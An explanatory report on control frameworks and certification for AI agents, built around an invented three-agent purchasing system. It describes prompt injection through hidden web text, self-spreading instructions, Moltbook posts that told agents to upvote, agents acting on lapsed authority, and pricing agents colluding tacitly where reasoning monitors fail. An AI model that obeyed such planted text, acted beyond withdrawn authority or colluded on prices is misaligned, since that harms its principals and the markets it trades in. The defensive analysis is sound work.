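# Controls Frameworks and Certification for Secure AI Agents

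## What controls, certificates and accreditation are

A controls framework is a list of safeguards against a type of risk, written so that an outsider can check each one. In certification, an outside body checks the safeguards and issues a formal statement of the result. Food producers and cloud companies have long used both. The practice is new for AI agents, but some programmes exist. AIUC-1 covers the agents themselves, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI.

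### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop. A program that looks for a flight, finds it full, tries the next day and books a seat is an agent, while a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not.

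The software around the model turns the model's output into actions, and it can hold an action until a person approves it. Two companies may therefore run the same model and face quite different risks, because one lets it read documents and the other lets it send money. A certifier is concerned with the agent implementation, which is one deployed agent system as it runs, including its model version, instructions, tools, memory, permissions and surrounding software.

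Every agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. The link between them may be a message, a call from one program to another, or just a shared file. From talks with companies, Reid and colleagues learned that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose in mid-2026. The main exceptions were coding tools that start several worker agents at once, and office assistants that encounter each other in shared documents and calendars.

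Prompt injection is the weakness that comes up most often below. Someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them against its principal's wishes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies abroad, lists this among the vulnerabilities that agents inherit from their underlying language model. The model cannot reliably distinguish its principal's instructions from instructions in a web page, and Daily Security Review's *Five Intelligence Agencies Agree* adds that the known defences reduce the risk without removing it. A chatbot that follows hidden instructions only writes something wrong, while an agent may also take a wrong action, such as paying a bill.

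### An invented example: the purchasing system

The company in this example does not exist. It makes pumps, and it rents a purchasing system from a software supplier. The system has three agents:

- A coordinating agent takes requests from staff, hands out the work and negotiates with sellers' agents on an online marketplace.
- A research agent reads the web and compares products and sellers.
- A payment agent pays invoices from the company's account. Above $5,000 it must wait for a person to approve.

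The pump company is the principal of all three. The sellers' agents are counterparty agents, which means that other organisations run them.

Now suppose a dishonest seller hides a line on its product page in white text on a white background. The line tells any purchasing assistant to report this seller as already approved, with an invoice due today. The research agent copies the claim into its summary. The coordinating agent treats the summary as fact and forwards an invoice for $4,800, and the payment agent pays it. No agent exceeded its permissions. Someone who tested the payment agent alone, with honest requests from the coordinating agent, would have found nothing wrong.

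This is one failure mode, a specific way a system can go wrong. How far the company can protect itself depends on where the problem starts. It can change the payment agent's permissions the same afternoon. It cannot inspect a seller's agent, so it has to rely on the terms the marketplace imposes on all traders. It shares no rules with the author of a random web page. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three governance tiers by how much shared rule-making binds the interacting agents. In a "singular" deployment, one organisation governs all the agents; in a "federated" one, several organisations accept a common framework; and in an "open" one, there is no central authority. The purchasing system operates in all three tiers on a normal working day.

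### The parts of a control

A control is a technical or organisational safeguard, stated so that someone can check whether it is in place and works. "Agents must be safe" is a principle rather than a control. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* groups controls under principles like this one. It lists three controls under safety: a kill switch, a limit on how fast and how widely the agent may act, and a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that keeps the agent away from other systems. It also lists the sandbox under security, because one control can serve several principles.

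Special Publication 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the catalogue of controls that other documents in this field cite most often. Many of its controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. AU-4 requires enough storage for audit records to meet retention requirements that the organisation specifies. AC-1 has blanks for the official who must manage the access policy, how often the policy must be reviewed, and which events must prompt a review. The chosen values become part of the control, and assessors judge the organisation against the completed text.

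Taken together, these pieces give five things to settle for any control. Here they are for one safeguard in the purchasing system:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | No outsider can cause a payment by planting text where an agent will read it. |
| Requirement | The payment software refuses every transfer to a bank account that is missing from the approved list. Only finance staff can edit the list. |
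| Owner | The head of accounts payable |
| Evidence | The list's edit history, the log of refused transfers, and the results of trial payments to unlisted accounts |
| Frequency of checking | Monthly, and after any change to the model, the instructions or the tools |

The refusal happens in ordinary software outside the language model, so a sentence on a web page cannot switch it off. That makes it a better safeguard than instructing the agent to be careful, and much easier to check.

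NIST mostly uses "requirement" for an obligation, such as a law or a contract, that an organisation selects controls to meet. In certification, the word also means the sentence an assessor tests against, and the table uses it that way.

Controls also differ in when they act. In Reid and colleagues' terms, the approved list is a prevention control. A daily check of the bank statement, with a way to recall a payment, would be a recovery control, and the log that both rely on would be a foundational control. The monthly trial payments are an assurance activity because they test whether the other controls work. Reid and colleagues don't prescribe any of these for everybody. A company that buys paper clips can tolerate a higher failure rate than a hospital that buys medicines.

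### Common controls frameworks and inherited controls

A large company must comply with many laws and standards, most of which require similar things in different words. A common controls framework is one set of controls mapped to many of these laws and standards, so that the company implements and evidences each control once. The software company Adobe publishes its own, which condenses roughly 4,300 requirements from some twenty standards into about 315 controls in 25 domains. Nearly half of those requirements come from two government programmes, Japan's and Australia's. The reduction of almost fourteen to one reflects real overlap and probably some coarser wording, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

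NIST uses "common control" differently, to mean a safeguard that several systems inherit from whoever runs it. If the pump company has one login service for all its software, the purchasing system gets the protection while another team builds, assesses and monitors the service. This saves money, but NIST warns that it also creates a single point of failure. A less obvious problem is that the values filled into a control's blanks may not suit every system that inherits it. If the company's central logging service keeps records for 30 days but disputes with sellers last for months, the purchasing system inherits a retention period that is too short.

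A crosswalk is a table that maps the controls of one framework to those of another. An overlay is a published adjustment of a general control catalogue to one kind of system. NIST plans overlays for single agents and for multi-agent systems. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, has used the terms "Super Intelligence" and "SI agents" since October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to stop using "Artificial Intelligence", but the planned overlays cover the same systems as before.

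### From a control to an accredited certificate

Once an organisation has chosen its controls from a framework, somebody has to assess them. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), the assessor determines whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A control can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. For example, the pump company's payment software may check an approved list of sellers before every payment, but if finance staff add whichever seller the research agent recommends, a dishonest seller can still get paid.

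ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets out the standard vocabulary, classifies assessments by who performs them. If the supplier of the purchasing system checks its own product, the assessment is first-party and the resulting statement is called a declaration. The assessment is still first-party if the supplier hires a consultant who acts under its control. If the pump company sends its own auditor, the assessment is second-party, because the pump company means to use the product. Certification requires a third party that is independent of the supplier and has no user interest in the product.

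In a certification programme, the scheme owner writes the rules about what the programme covers, which requirements apply and how to assess them. The certification body assesses applicants and issues certificates. ISO/IEC allows one organisation to fill both roles.

Each certificate has a scope, the range of things it covers. To keep the certificate valid, the certification body repeats some of its checks, which ISO/IEC calls surveillance. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirements. A valid certificate does not by itself give the buyer a legal guarantee, so a buyer who wants one needs a contract.

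Accreditation is a formal finding by a higher body that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. The accreditation body, usually the national one for the country concerned, examines the certifier and does not certify agents. Since January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has filled the international role that two older associations used to share. ISO writes standards but does not accredit certifiers or, as its website states, issue certificates, so a firm that advertises itself as "certified by ISO" is misdescribing what it holds.

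Accreditation is voluntary in most countries, according to *What is certification?* (2021) from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). A certificate can therefore be genuine even if nobody has examined the body that issued it. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* directs buyers to a global database that lists only accredited certificates.

### Certificates, audit reports and benchmark scores

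A supplier that wants to reassure the pump company could send it several different kinds of document. The most direct is a product certificate, which shows that a certifier has checked that the product itself meets stated requirements.

Management-system certification covers how an organisation runs its affairs, including its policies, responsibilities and reviews. People often confuse it with product certification. IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* explains that when a food company's safety management system is certified, its products are not, they may still need a recall, and the certifier has not verified full compliance with the law. Similarly, the supplier could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its research agent still follows instructions hidden in white text on white pages.

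American business customers more often ask for a SOC 2 report. An independent accounting firm writes the report under the rules of the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, but does not issue a certificate. Blanco-Best's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a witness's written statement posted on the US Department of Labor's website, lists three components of the fuller version, called type 2. First, the supplier's management describes its system. Second, management asserts in writing that the description is fair and that the controls were well designed and worked throughout a given period. Third, the auditor gives an opinion on those assertions and lists the tests and their results.

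That list of tests is more useful to a careful reader than a seal, but only parties who know the system and its risks well enough to interpret the list can see it. The auditor also measures the controls against commitments the supplier has made to its customers. If the supplier has promised nothing about hidden instructions, the report may contain little about them.

Accountants call this work attestation, but the word has other meanings. ISO/IEC uses it for issuing any statement that something meets the requirements set for it, including declarations, certificates and accreditation. Reid and colleagues use it for a claim about an agent, such as its model version or permissions, that a counterparty can verify without trusting whoever made the claim. If a contract requires "attestation" without further detail, the word could mean any of these.

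A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system got right. Even a careful laboratory can produce one without stating a requirement or deciding that the system has met it. The larger problem is validity, Reid and colleagues' term for how well a test result predicts behaviour in deployment. A model might resist 98 of 100 planted instructions in a laboratory where it has no tools and talks to no other agents. The pump company would learn something about the model from that result, but little about its three agents and the marketplace. A certifier can still use benchmark results as one piece of evidence.

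### What a buyer wants to learn from a certificate

The pump company must decide whether to let this system spend its money, and with what limits. A certificate helps if it answers questions that the company cannot easily answer for itself. The company needs to know whether the certifier examined the version now on offer, with the same model and tools, and with all three agents connected. It also needs to know whether anyone planted instructions on a web page to see what the payment agent would do, how many times they tried, and how often the attack succeeded. A bare "pass" doesn't show whether there were ten attempts or ten thousand. The certificate should also give the date of the tests and list the changes that would invalidate them. The supplier is probably paying the certifier, so somebody else should have checked the certifier's work.

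It should also ask which controls the certificate leaves to the customer. The supplier can build software that refuses payments to unlisted accounts, but the pump company's finance staff decide who goes on the list. NIST sees a risk whenever two parties share a control without settling who manages which part. If the certificate doesn't specify this division, the company may assume that the supplier screens new sellers, while the supplier assumes that the company does.

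## How to write controls for risks that arise between agents

The dishonest seller in the purchasing example collected $4,800 although every agent stayed within its permissions. The problem was what one agent passed to the next. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) call security "non-compositional" because agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. A company that writes controls for each agent separately will therefore miss some risks. Reid and colleagues set out a procedure for finding these risks.

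### From a governance tier to a list of controls

The company first classifies the link between each pair of agents that can affect one another as singular, federated or open, based on the minimum shared rule-making it can count on. It can easily misclassify a link. For example, a business that built its service desk for human customers may believe that it governs every agent involved, overlooking that a customer could send their own agent to request a refund.

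Next the company lists its risk factors, which are conditions that make a failure more likely without being failures themselves. Reid and colleagues describe 25. Ten can arise inside one organisation, nine more appear when several organisations share an environment, and six more appear in open environments, so a company whose agents operate on the open internet has to consider all 25. One of the first ten is that agents pass each other free text, as the research agent does in the purchasing system, though the pump company could run the system that way for years without trouble.

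The company then names the mechanism that connects each risk factor to a failure mode. In the purchasing system, the free text lets a seller's claim look like one of the company's own records, so a false approval passes from the web page to the payment agent. Writing down the mechanism makes it easier to see where a control could interrupt it. Here, a form with fixed fields would block the false approval, because the research agent would have no field for declaring a seller approved.

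The company chooses its prevention, recovery, foundational and assurance controls only after that. A prevention control can remove the risk factor or interrupt the mechanism. Reid and colleagues class a small set of permissions as a recovery control against spreading instructions, rather than a prevention control, because it limits what a compromised agent can do but does not stop the compromise.

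Some failures occur in the interaction between agents, and others in four practices that surround it: attribution (working out who caused an outcome), authorisation, oversight and evaluation. For example, if an agent negotiates flawlessly but makes a purchase after approval for it was withdrawn, authorisation has failed, and clearer messages between the agents would not help.

### Who is able to apply each control

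The tier matters because it determines who can apply a control. Inside the purchasing system, for example, the supplier can build the form with fixed fields. Between companies, one firm may use "authorised" to mean that a manager has approved the purchase, while another uses it to mean that the account has enough credit. Reid and colleagues therefore use the agreement between the companies to define the words, have the marketplace's software reject messages that don't follow the form, and have each company make its own agent fill it in. On the open internet, nobody can impose either the definitions or the form.

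An organisation that deploys an agent there can either restrict it to a narrow set of harmless actions or adopt voluntary standards and deal with others who do the same. The infrastructure for voluntary standards is still immature. In both cases, the agent should treat every counterparty as untrusted.

The table shows how Reid and colleagues distribute the main controls for three failures.

| Failure | Deployer | Shared agreement | Shared infrastructure |
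|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that spread | Strip hidden text, rephrase outside text, give agents few permissions | Joint attack exercises | Monitored channels, labels that show where data came from |
| Purchase on an outdated limit | Recheck authority at each sensitive action, have a person approve large orders | Common meanings for terms such as "place order", rules for disputes | Confirmation of terms by both agents, a waiting period before deals become final |
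| High prices without communication | Fixed message forms, review of logs and reasoning | Compulsory use of the deployers' controls, sharing of monitoring data | Price monitoring across all sellers, automatic suspension |

### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

A planted instruction that triggers a bad action can also tell the agent that reads it to repeat it. Each agent that obeys will then pass the instruction to the agents it deals with, much as a computer worm copies itself. A compromised agent may also reword the instruction, which makes it harder to filter.

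An early count of such attempts comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, Simula, 2026) covers 19,802 posts from the first 72 hours, nearly half of all posts on the site, and a small share of the comments. It identifies 506 posts (2.6%) with embedded instructions for any agent that read them. One account wrote 60 of these, nearly all identical, telling agents to upvote the post and follow another account through the site's programming interface.

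The 506 are attempts, and Riegler and Gautam did not measure how many agents obeyed. Riegler also says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people had instructed the most manipulative agents to behave as they did.

Other work on Moltbook suggests that crude injections may not be the main danger. The Decoder describes an experiment in which security researchers posted stories linking to a harmless website of their own. More than 1,000 separate agent systems visited it within a week, whereas crude injections did not work. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), which draws on the same archive of posts, likewise rates philosophical appeals to agents' "liberation" as more effective than prompt injections.

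This weakens the most obvious control, a filter that looks for suspicious commands. Such a filter would let through a persuasive story or the plain sentence "this seller is already approved". Rephrasing the text has the same limitation, because the new version still contains the false claim.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) distinguishes two ways that bad content spreads between agents. In an infection, the text causes each agent that receives it to pass it on. In "propagation without compromise", properly working agents amplify something that a compromised agent wrote into a shared environment. Defences inside each agent address only infection. In the purchasing example, the coordinating agent and the payment agent were working properly but relied on a false claim, so making them more resistant to hidden commands would not have changed the outcome.

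Whether an infection grows depends on how many agents a message reaches and how often they obey. If a compromised agent's messages reach *k* others, and each obeys with probability *p*, the agent compromises *k* × *p* others on average. The infection can grow once that product exceeds one. At a success rate of 5%, this happens when messages reach more than twenty agents. In a forum where every agent reads every post, *k* reaches its maximum, the number of agents minus one. With 401 agents, a success rate of 1% would produce four new infections for every old one. The calculation assumes that each step is independent and that messages rarely loop back, so it describes only the early phase.

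Agents can also recover from an infection. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) models agents that chat in pairs. In this model, the infection keeps growing if the chance of catching it is more than twice the chance of recovery.

These sums are a reason to put controls on the whole channel. Capping how many agents one message can reach lowers *k*. Labelling each piece of data with its source lowers *p*, because the receiver can discount anything unverified. Reid and colleagues call this labelling taint tracing, and it works only if the label stays attached through every handoff. The pump company's supplier can arrange that among the three agents, but the marketplace would have to arrange it for messages between traders.

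According to Reid and colleagues, Moltbook also let anyone edit an existing post without logging in. An agent could check a post, find it harmless, and act on it after somebody had changed it.

### A purchase on an outdated spending limit

The same gap between checking and acting can occur without an attacker. Reid and colleagues imagine a company whose agent may spend $20,000 on servers. The agent checks its authority once and then negotiates for several days. Meanwhile, the responsible manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent does not check again and closes a deal above the new limit. By then the seller may have shipped the goods or set stock aside, so the buyer cannot undo the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

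Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) explains that existing defences assume a program with a fixed path. An agent makes a new plan for each request and mixes tool calls with reasoning, so gaps between check and use appear in unpredictable places.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about faulty approvals in three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the agent did. Santos-Grueiro also gave five language models tasks in which the authority for an action lapsed midway. The instructions stated the rule about authorisation, but without a notice of the change, all five models usually finished the task anyway, even when they could have looked up the change. A timely notice prevented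 nearly all unauthorised actions by three of the models, but fewer by the other two.

Telling an agent to recheck its limit is therefore a weak control, and it is better to put the check in the service that carries out the action. In a set of coding tasks, a service without this check published all twelve changes for which the agents had lost approval, while a service with it refused all twelve. After eleven of those refusals, the agents used a fallback for which they had separate permission, so the work could continue. The check added less than a millisecond on average.

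The check has to happen in the same indivisible step as the action, since a limit can change between a successful check and the payment. It also has to find a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose a manager approves a seller's first quote. The seller revises the quote, and a second manager approves the revision and then withdraws that approval. If software checks separately whether a live approval exists and whether the quote is current, both checks will pass, even though no live approval covers the current quote.

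The pump company and its supplier can do all of this themselves, because the limit and the payment software are theirs. They need the marketplace only for recovery, for example through a waiting period before deals become final.

### Pricing agents that settle on high prices

Suppose three sellers of pump seals each let an agent set prices and tell it to maximise profit. Each agent learns that the others match its price cuts and often follow its price rises. Prices settle well above the competitive level without any messages between the sellers. Economists call this tacit collusion. Agents could also collude openly or hide signals in their wording and bids, but a ban on communication does not prevent tacit collusion.

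Collusion between pricing algorithms is older than language models. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, in which margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations began using pricing algorithms. Language models also tend to collude in simulations. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which agents avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation. When the experimenters inserted concerns about a price war into the agents' reasoning, prices went up.

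One possible control is to read the agents' reasoning, which Reid and colleagues' example uses as the first line of defence, with price monitoring as the backup. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) gives reason to reverse that order. Lee and Park had nine models compete on price over 300 rounds and compared each model's stated reasons with the pattern in its actual prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level, with both two and three sellers. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately but gave a poor account of what drove its prices. A monitor might therefore catch a stated intent to cooperate, but honest reasoning evidently doesn't show that prices are competitive.

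Lee and Park also use a measure that could serve in a control. It needs two benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller gains by changing its own price alone. At the monopoly price, the sellers' joint profit is as high as possible. With two sellers and a product that cost 1 to make, these were about 1.47 and 1.92. The collusion score is then:

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

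A score of 0 means ordinary competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Outside a simulation, somebody has to estimate the costs and demand used to calculate these benchmarks, and sellers may dispute the estimates.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that tacit collusion weakened when the competing agents differed, and that in one test a plain instruction not to collude brought prices close to cost. But sellers profit from high prices, so they have little reason to give that instruction. This is why Reid and colleagues want the shared agreement to make the sellers' controls compulsory. The marketplace sees everyone's prices, so it then has to monitor the result. The pump company pays the higher price and can do little except ask for quotes elsewhere.

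### Three control statements for the purchasing system

The numbers in these statements are invented, and a real company would base them on the losses it can bear. Each table starts with a vague version of the same control.

| Part | Outdated limits |
|---|---|
| Vague version | "The payment agent respects current spending limits." |
| Requirement | In the same indivisible step that releases a payment, the payment software confirms that one live approval covers the seller, amount and invoice, and that the amount is within the limit then in force. Otherwise it refuses. |
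| Owner | The pump company's head of accounts payable |
| Threshold | No payment above the limit in force at the moment of release |
| Evidence | A log of each payment with its approval, the limit and the time of the check; the history of changes to the limit |
| Test | In a copy of the system, a tester lowers the limit or withdraws the approval after the agent has read it, in 200 trials with different delays. In 50 further trials nothing changes. |
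| Pass criterion | No unauthorised payment in the 200 trials, and at least 49 of the 50 valid payments go through |

The vague version does not define when a limit counts as current, so an agent that checked the limit on Monday and paid on Thursday might satisfy one assessor and fail with another. The test includes 50 valid payments because software that refused every payment would otherwise pass.

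| Part | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Vague version | "The agents are protected against prompt injection." |
| Requirement | The research agent reports in a form with fixed fields, each labelled with its source. Approvals and bank details come only from the pump company's own records. The system never copies free text from outside into messages to other organisations. |
| Owner | The supplier's head of security |
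| Threshold | No approval or bank detail from an outside source, and no outside free text in outgoing messages |
| Evidence | The definition of the form, the log of rejected messages, and a monthly sample of 100 reports with their source labels |
| Test | A tester plants 300 texts on web pages and in sellers' messages: 100 hidden commands, 100 persuasive stories, and 100 requests to pass the text on. The agents also make 100 ordinary product comparisons. |
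| Pass criterion | No planted text changes an approval or bank detail or appears in an outgoing message, and the agents complete at least 95 of the ordinary comparisons |

The vague version doesn't define what counts as protection, so a supplier could install any filter and claim to comply. The test includes stories because they worked better than commands on Moltbook. The control's owner is at the supplier because the pump company rents the system and cannot change the form.

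| Part | High prices without communication |
|---|---|
| Vague version | "The marketplace monitors sellers for anticompetitive behaviour." |
| Requirement | Each day, the marketplace calculates how far the average price of each product has moved from the estimated competitive price (0) towards the estimated monopoly price (1). Above the threshold, it suspends automatic price rises until an analyst has reviewed the case. |
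| Owner | The marketplace's head of trading rules |
| Threshold | A score above 0.3 on 14 consecutive days |
| Evidence | The daily scores, the estimates behind them, and a record of each suspension and review |
| Test | An outside economist runs 100 simulated price histories through the monitor. In 50 the sellers collude. In the other 50 they compete while their costs rise. |
| Pass criterion | The monitor flags at least 45 of the collusive histories and at most two of the competitive ones |

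This score uses prices because the marketplace has no data on the sellers' profits. If the competitive price of a seal is $147 and the monopoly price is $192, the threshold is $160.50. The rising costs in the test matter because a monitor that simply reacts to higher prices would penalize sellers when a raw material becomes more expensive.

Clarity and secrecy conflict here. For automatic cut-offs on shared resources, Reid and colleagues advise hiding the trigger from participants so that their agents cannot game it. The same reasoning applies to prices, so the assessor should know the figure of 0.3 but the sellers should not. The pump company cannot operate this control itself, but it can ask the marketplace to do so before agreeing to trade there.

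### Prescribing a mechanism or an outcome

A requirement can specify a mechanism, such as a form with fixed fields, or an outcome, such as "no outside text changes an approval". If it specifies a mechanism, the supplier knows what to build and the assessor can often check it by reading the configuration. But the mechanism may not prevent the harm. For example, an agent can overcharge while a monitor reads its reasoning, even if that reasoning is honest. Requiring a specific mechanism can also tie suppliers to an old method after a better one has appeared.

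A control that specifies an outcome leaves the choice of design open, and Santos-Grueiro's results give some support for this approach. Services with their own built-in checks were as safe as those that used Santos-Grueiro's tool, when both enforced the same conditions.

A control that prescribes an outcome has to be tested, and tests can miss failures. If the payment software leaves five milliseconds between the check and the payment, two hundred trials could easily miss that gap, while a competent reader of the code would notice it. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, and Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) report in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that existing security frameworks cover this area poorly. It therefore makes sense to prescribe the outcome wherever testers can reliably provoke the failure, and to prescribe a mechanism as well where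 they can't. The first control statement prescribes both, since it forbids payments above the current limit and requires the check and the payment to happen in one indivisible step.

Reid and colleagues prescribe neither. For each failure, they offer a selection of possible controls, which they do not claim is complete. They leave the choice to the deployer because the likelihood of harm, its severity, and the costs of the controls differ between deployments.

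That advice is sensible for a company managing its own risk, but it gives a certifier nothing to test against, because two suppliers could follow the procedure faithfully and produce different lists. In a certification programme, the scheme owner has to set the requirements and thresholds, or at least say who does.

### Failures that no single organisation can control

In open environments, some control statements would have nobody to name as owner, most clearly those about identity. The pump company might check an unknown seller's reputation before buying, but one party can register many agents that praise each other (a Sybil attack). Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook that could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million registered agents.

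The remedy would be to tie each agent to a verified person or organisation. Technical standards for this exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials, and no one could compel every agent's owner to get one. Credentials are also hard to revoke, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might still accept them.

Stopping a failure that has begun is just as hard. If someone poisons a popular tool in a public registry, agents at dozens of companies may pick up the attacker's instructions within hours. Each company can switch off its own agents, but nobody can halt the spread across registries and marketplaces with different operators. Stock exchanges have automatic trading halts for comparable emergencies, but an operator that stopped agents everywhere might have no legal protection against claims over the interruption.

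Other failures can occur even when every agent does what its owner wants and no one is at fault. Suppose thousands of shopping agents all move their owners to the cheapest insurer. The insurer raises its price to cope with the rush, so the agents all move to the next cheapest, which does the same. A marketplace could slow this cycle by requiring delays, but agents that shop across the open web have no common marketplace to impose them.

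The pump company can at least limit its exposure by refusing sellers without a verified identity or capping the value of orders with them, and by breaking off contact when an agent's behaviour changes. Reid and colleagues suggest a government-funded standards body to address the missing credentials, but report that none has taken on the task.

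## Choosing and combining existing control catalogues

A scheme owner can reuse many of the hundreds of controls that government agencies and industry groups have already published, because an agent needs many of the same safeguards as other business software, such as access limits, logs and backups. It is harder to find what the existing catalogues leave out about agents, and to tell when requirements in two catalogues are equivalent.

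### What the main publications offer

SP 800-53 is a good base for most organisations because its controls are full sentences that an assessor can test once the organisation has filled in the blanks. NIST sorts the controls into 20 families and offers three baselines, which are ready-made selections for systems whose failure would cause low, moderate or high harm.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The first version has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, and most of them come from the Alliance's older matrix for cloud services. The Alliance's labs site also has unofficial AI-assisted drafts, so a framework should cite the published matrix.

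OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It ranks ten risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, and suggests mitigations for each.

In October 2025, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (abbreviated CSA, like the Alliance) published a draft addendum that extends its general guidelines for AI systems to securing agentic AI. In January 2026, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a governance framework for agentic AI that covers limits on risk before deployment, human accountability, technical controls and the responsibilities of end users.

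In 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance groups risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. It advises organisations to manage agents within their existing security programmes.

| Publication | What one entry is | Main audience | On interacting agents |
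|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | A control with blanks, sometimes with optional enhancements | People who run, secure or assess information systems | Nothing specific, but controls on communicating services can apply |
| AI Controls Matrix | A control objective, with the role that owns it | Providers and customers of AI services | Mainly general controls on identity, access and encryption |
| OWASP Top 10 | A ranked risk with suggested mitigations | Developers and security teams | Separate entries for insecure messages between agents and for cascading failures |
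| Singapore's addendum | A measure tied to a stage in the system's life | System owners | Owners map the workflow, which can include handoffs between agents |
| Singapore's framework | A recommended practice | Organisations that deploy agents | Advice to test agents together as well as singly |
| Five Eyes guidance | A recommended practice, grouped by risk | Organisations that adopt agents, and their suppliers | Failures that spread through connected agents; a verified identity for each agent |

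Only SP 800-53 and the matrix have wording close to a testable requirement. The other four are better for identifying risks and finding ideas, which somebody has to turn into requirements. Certification programmes such as AIUC-1 and the Alliance's STAR for AI have done some of that work.

### How well existing frameworks cover multi-agent threats

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against a list of threats to multi-agent systems. They first assembled an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. A generative AI model then searched it for threats that a single model would not face and produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them. The final list has 193 items in nine categories.

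Each framework received 1 point on an item for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. A framework covers an item if it received at least 2 points. The table shows the four frameworks with the highest coverage.

| Framework | Items covered | Items with direct, specific guidance |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic security work | 65.3% | 14.5% |
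| Generative AI toolkit of the US Defense Department's digital and AI office | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a research threat model with defences | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques | 52.8% | 9.8% |

The headline figures depend heavily on counting indirect guidance. OWASP gives direct guidance on just 28 of the 193 items. MITRE ATLAS rises from fourth to second among these four if only direct guidance counts. The right-hand column is more useful to a company that wants wording for its own controls.

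The study also contradicts itself. Its abstract states that no framework covers a majority of any category, yet OWASP averages 2.16 points on identity and provenance. Uncovered items score 1 and covered items score at most 3, so the average cannot exceed 1 + 2 × the share covered. OWASP must therefore cover at least 58% of that category. The data do support the weaker claim that every category averages less than 1.6 points across all 16 frameworks.

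Another weakness is that every item has equal weight. Data leakage, non-determinism (an agent behaving differently from one run to the next) and trust exploitation have 34 items each, together more than half of the total. Injection has seven, less than 4%, so a framework could ignore prompt injection and lose very little. Some threats are also barely about security. One describes customer-service agents that store user feedback in separate databases, so nobody notices a shared problem with refunds.

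Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the threats are plausible attacks that may not exist in any real product. The scores measure what a document discusses, and even a specific control can fail. They also don't cover the latest guidance from the Five Eyes agencies, because the two joint publications described in the study date from 2023 and 2024. Nguyen and colleagues found nothing in either about verifying trust between agents.

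The results are still useful for finding gaps. Non-determinism has the lowest average, 1.23, followed by data leakage at 1.34. OWASP leads or ties in four categories, while MITRE ATLAS does best on trust exploitation and the Defense Department's toolkit does best on non-determinism. These differences are a reason to draw on several sources, even though the exact percentages deserve little confidence.

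### Building one framework from several sources

Suppose the supplier of the purchasing system wants one set of controls that will satisfy its customers, their auditors and a future certifier. It first lists the laws, contracts and standards it has to meet, then chooses one catalogue as the base. It also needs a list of failures specific to its own agents, which it can produce by following Reid and colleagues' procedure.

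The supplier then splits each entry in the other sources into single requirements. This is tedious, but one entry often contains several. For example, IAM-14 in the Alliance's matrix requires strong authentication for people and also requires digital certificates, or something equally secure, for "system identities". The supplier might meet only one of these requirements and wrongly mark the whole entry as done.

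For each demand, the supplier looks for a control in the base that covers it, and writes a new one if there is none. NIST's 2024 guide to mapping standards defines five relationships between two entries. The first can equal the second, contain it, be contained in it, overlap with it, or be unrelated to it. The direction of containment matters for evidence. If the supplier shows that all its software authenticates itself, it has also shown this for the payment agent, but evidence about the payment agent alone doesn't cover the rest of the software.

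When sources set different values, the supplier can often adopt the strictest. If one contract requires it to keep logs for 90 days and another for a year, keeping them for a year satisfies both. This doesn't work when one source sets a minimum and another a maximum. A customer may want full transcripts kept for two years while a privacy rule requires the supplier to delete personal data after six months. The supplier would then have to separate the personal data from the rest of the transcripts or renegotiate. A crosswalk that recorded both requirements as "log retention" would hide the conflict.

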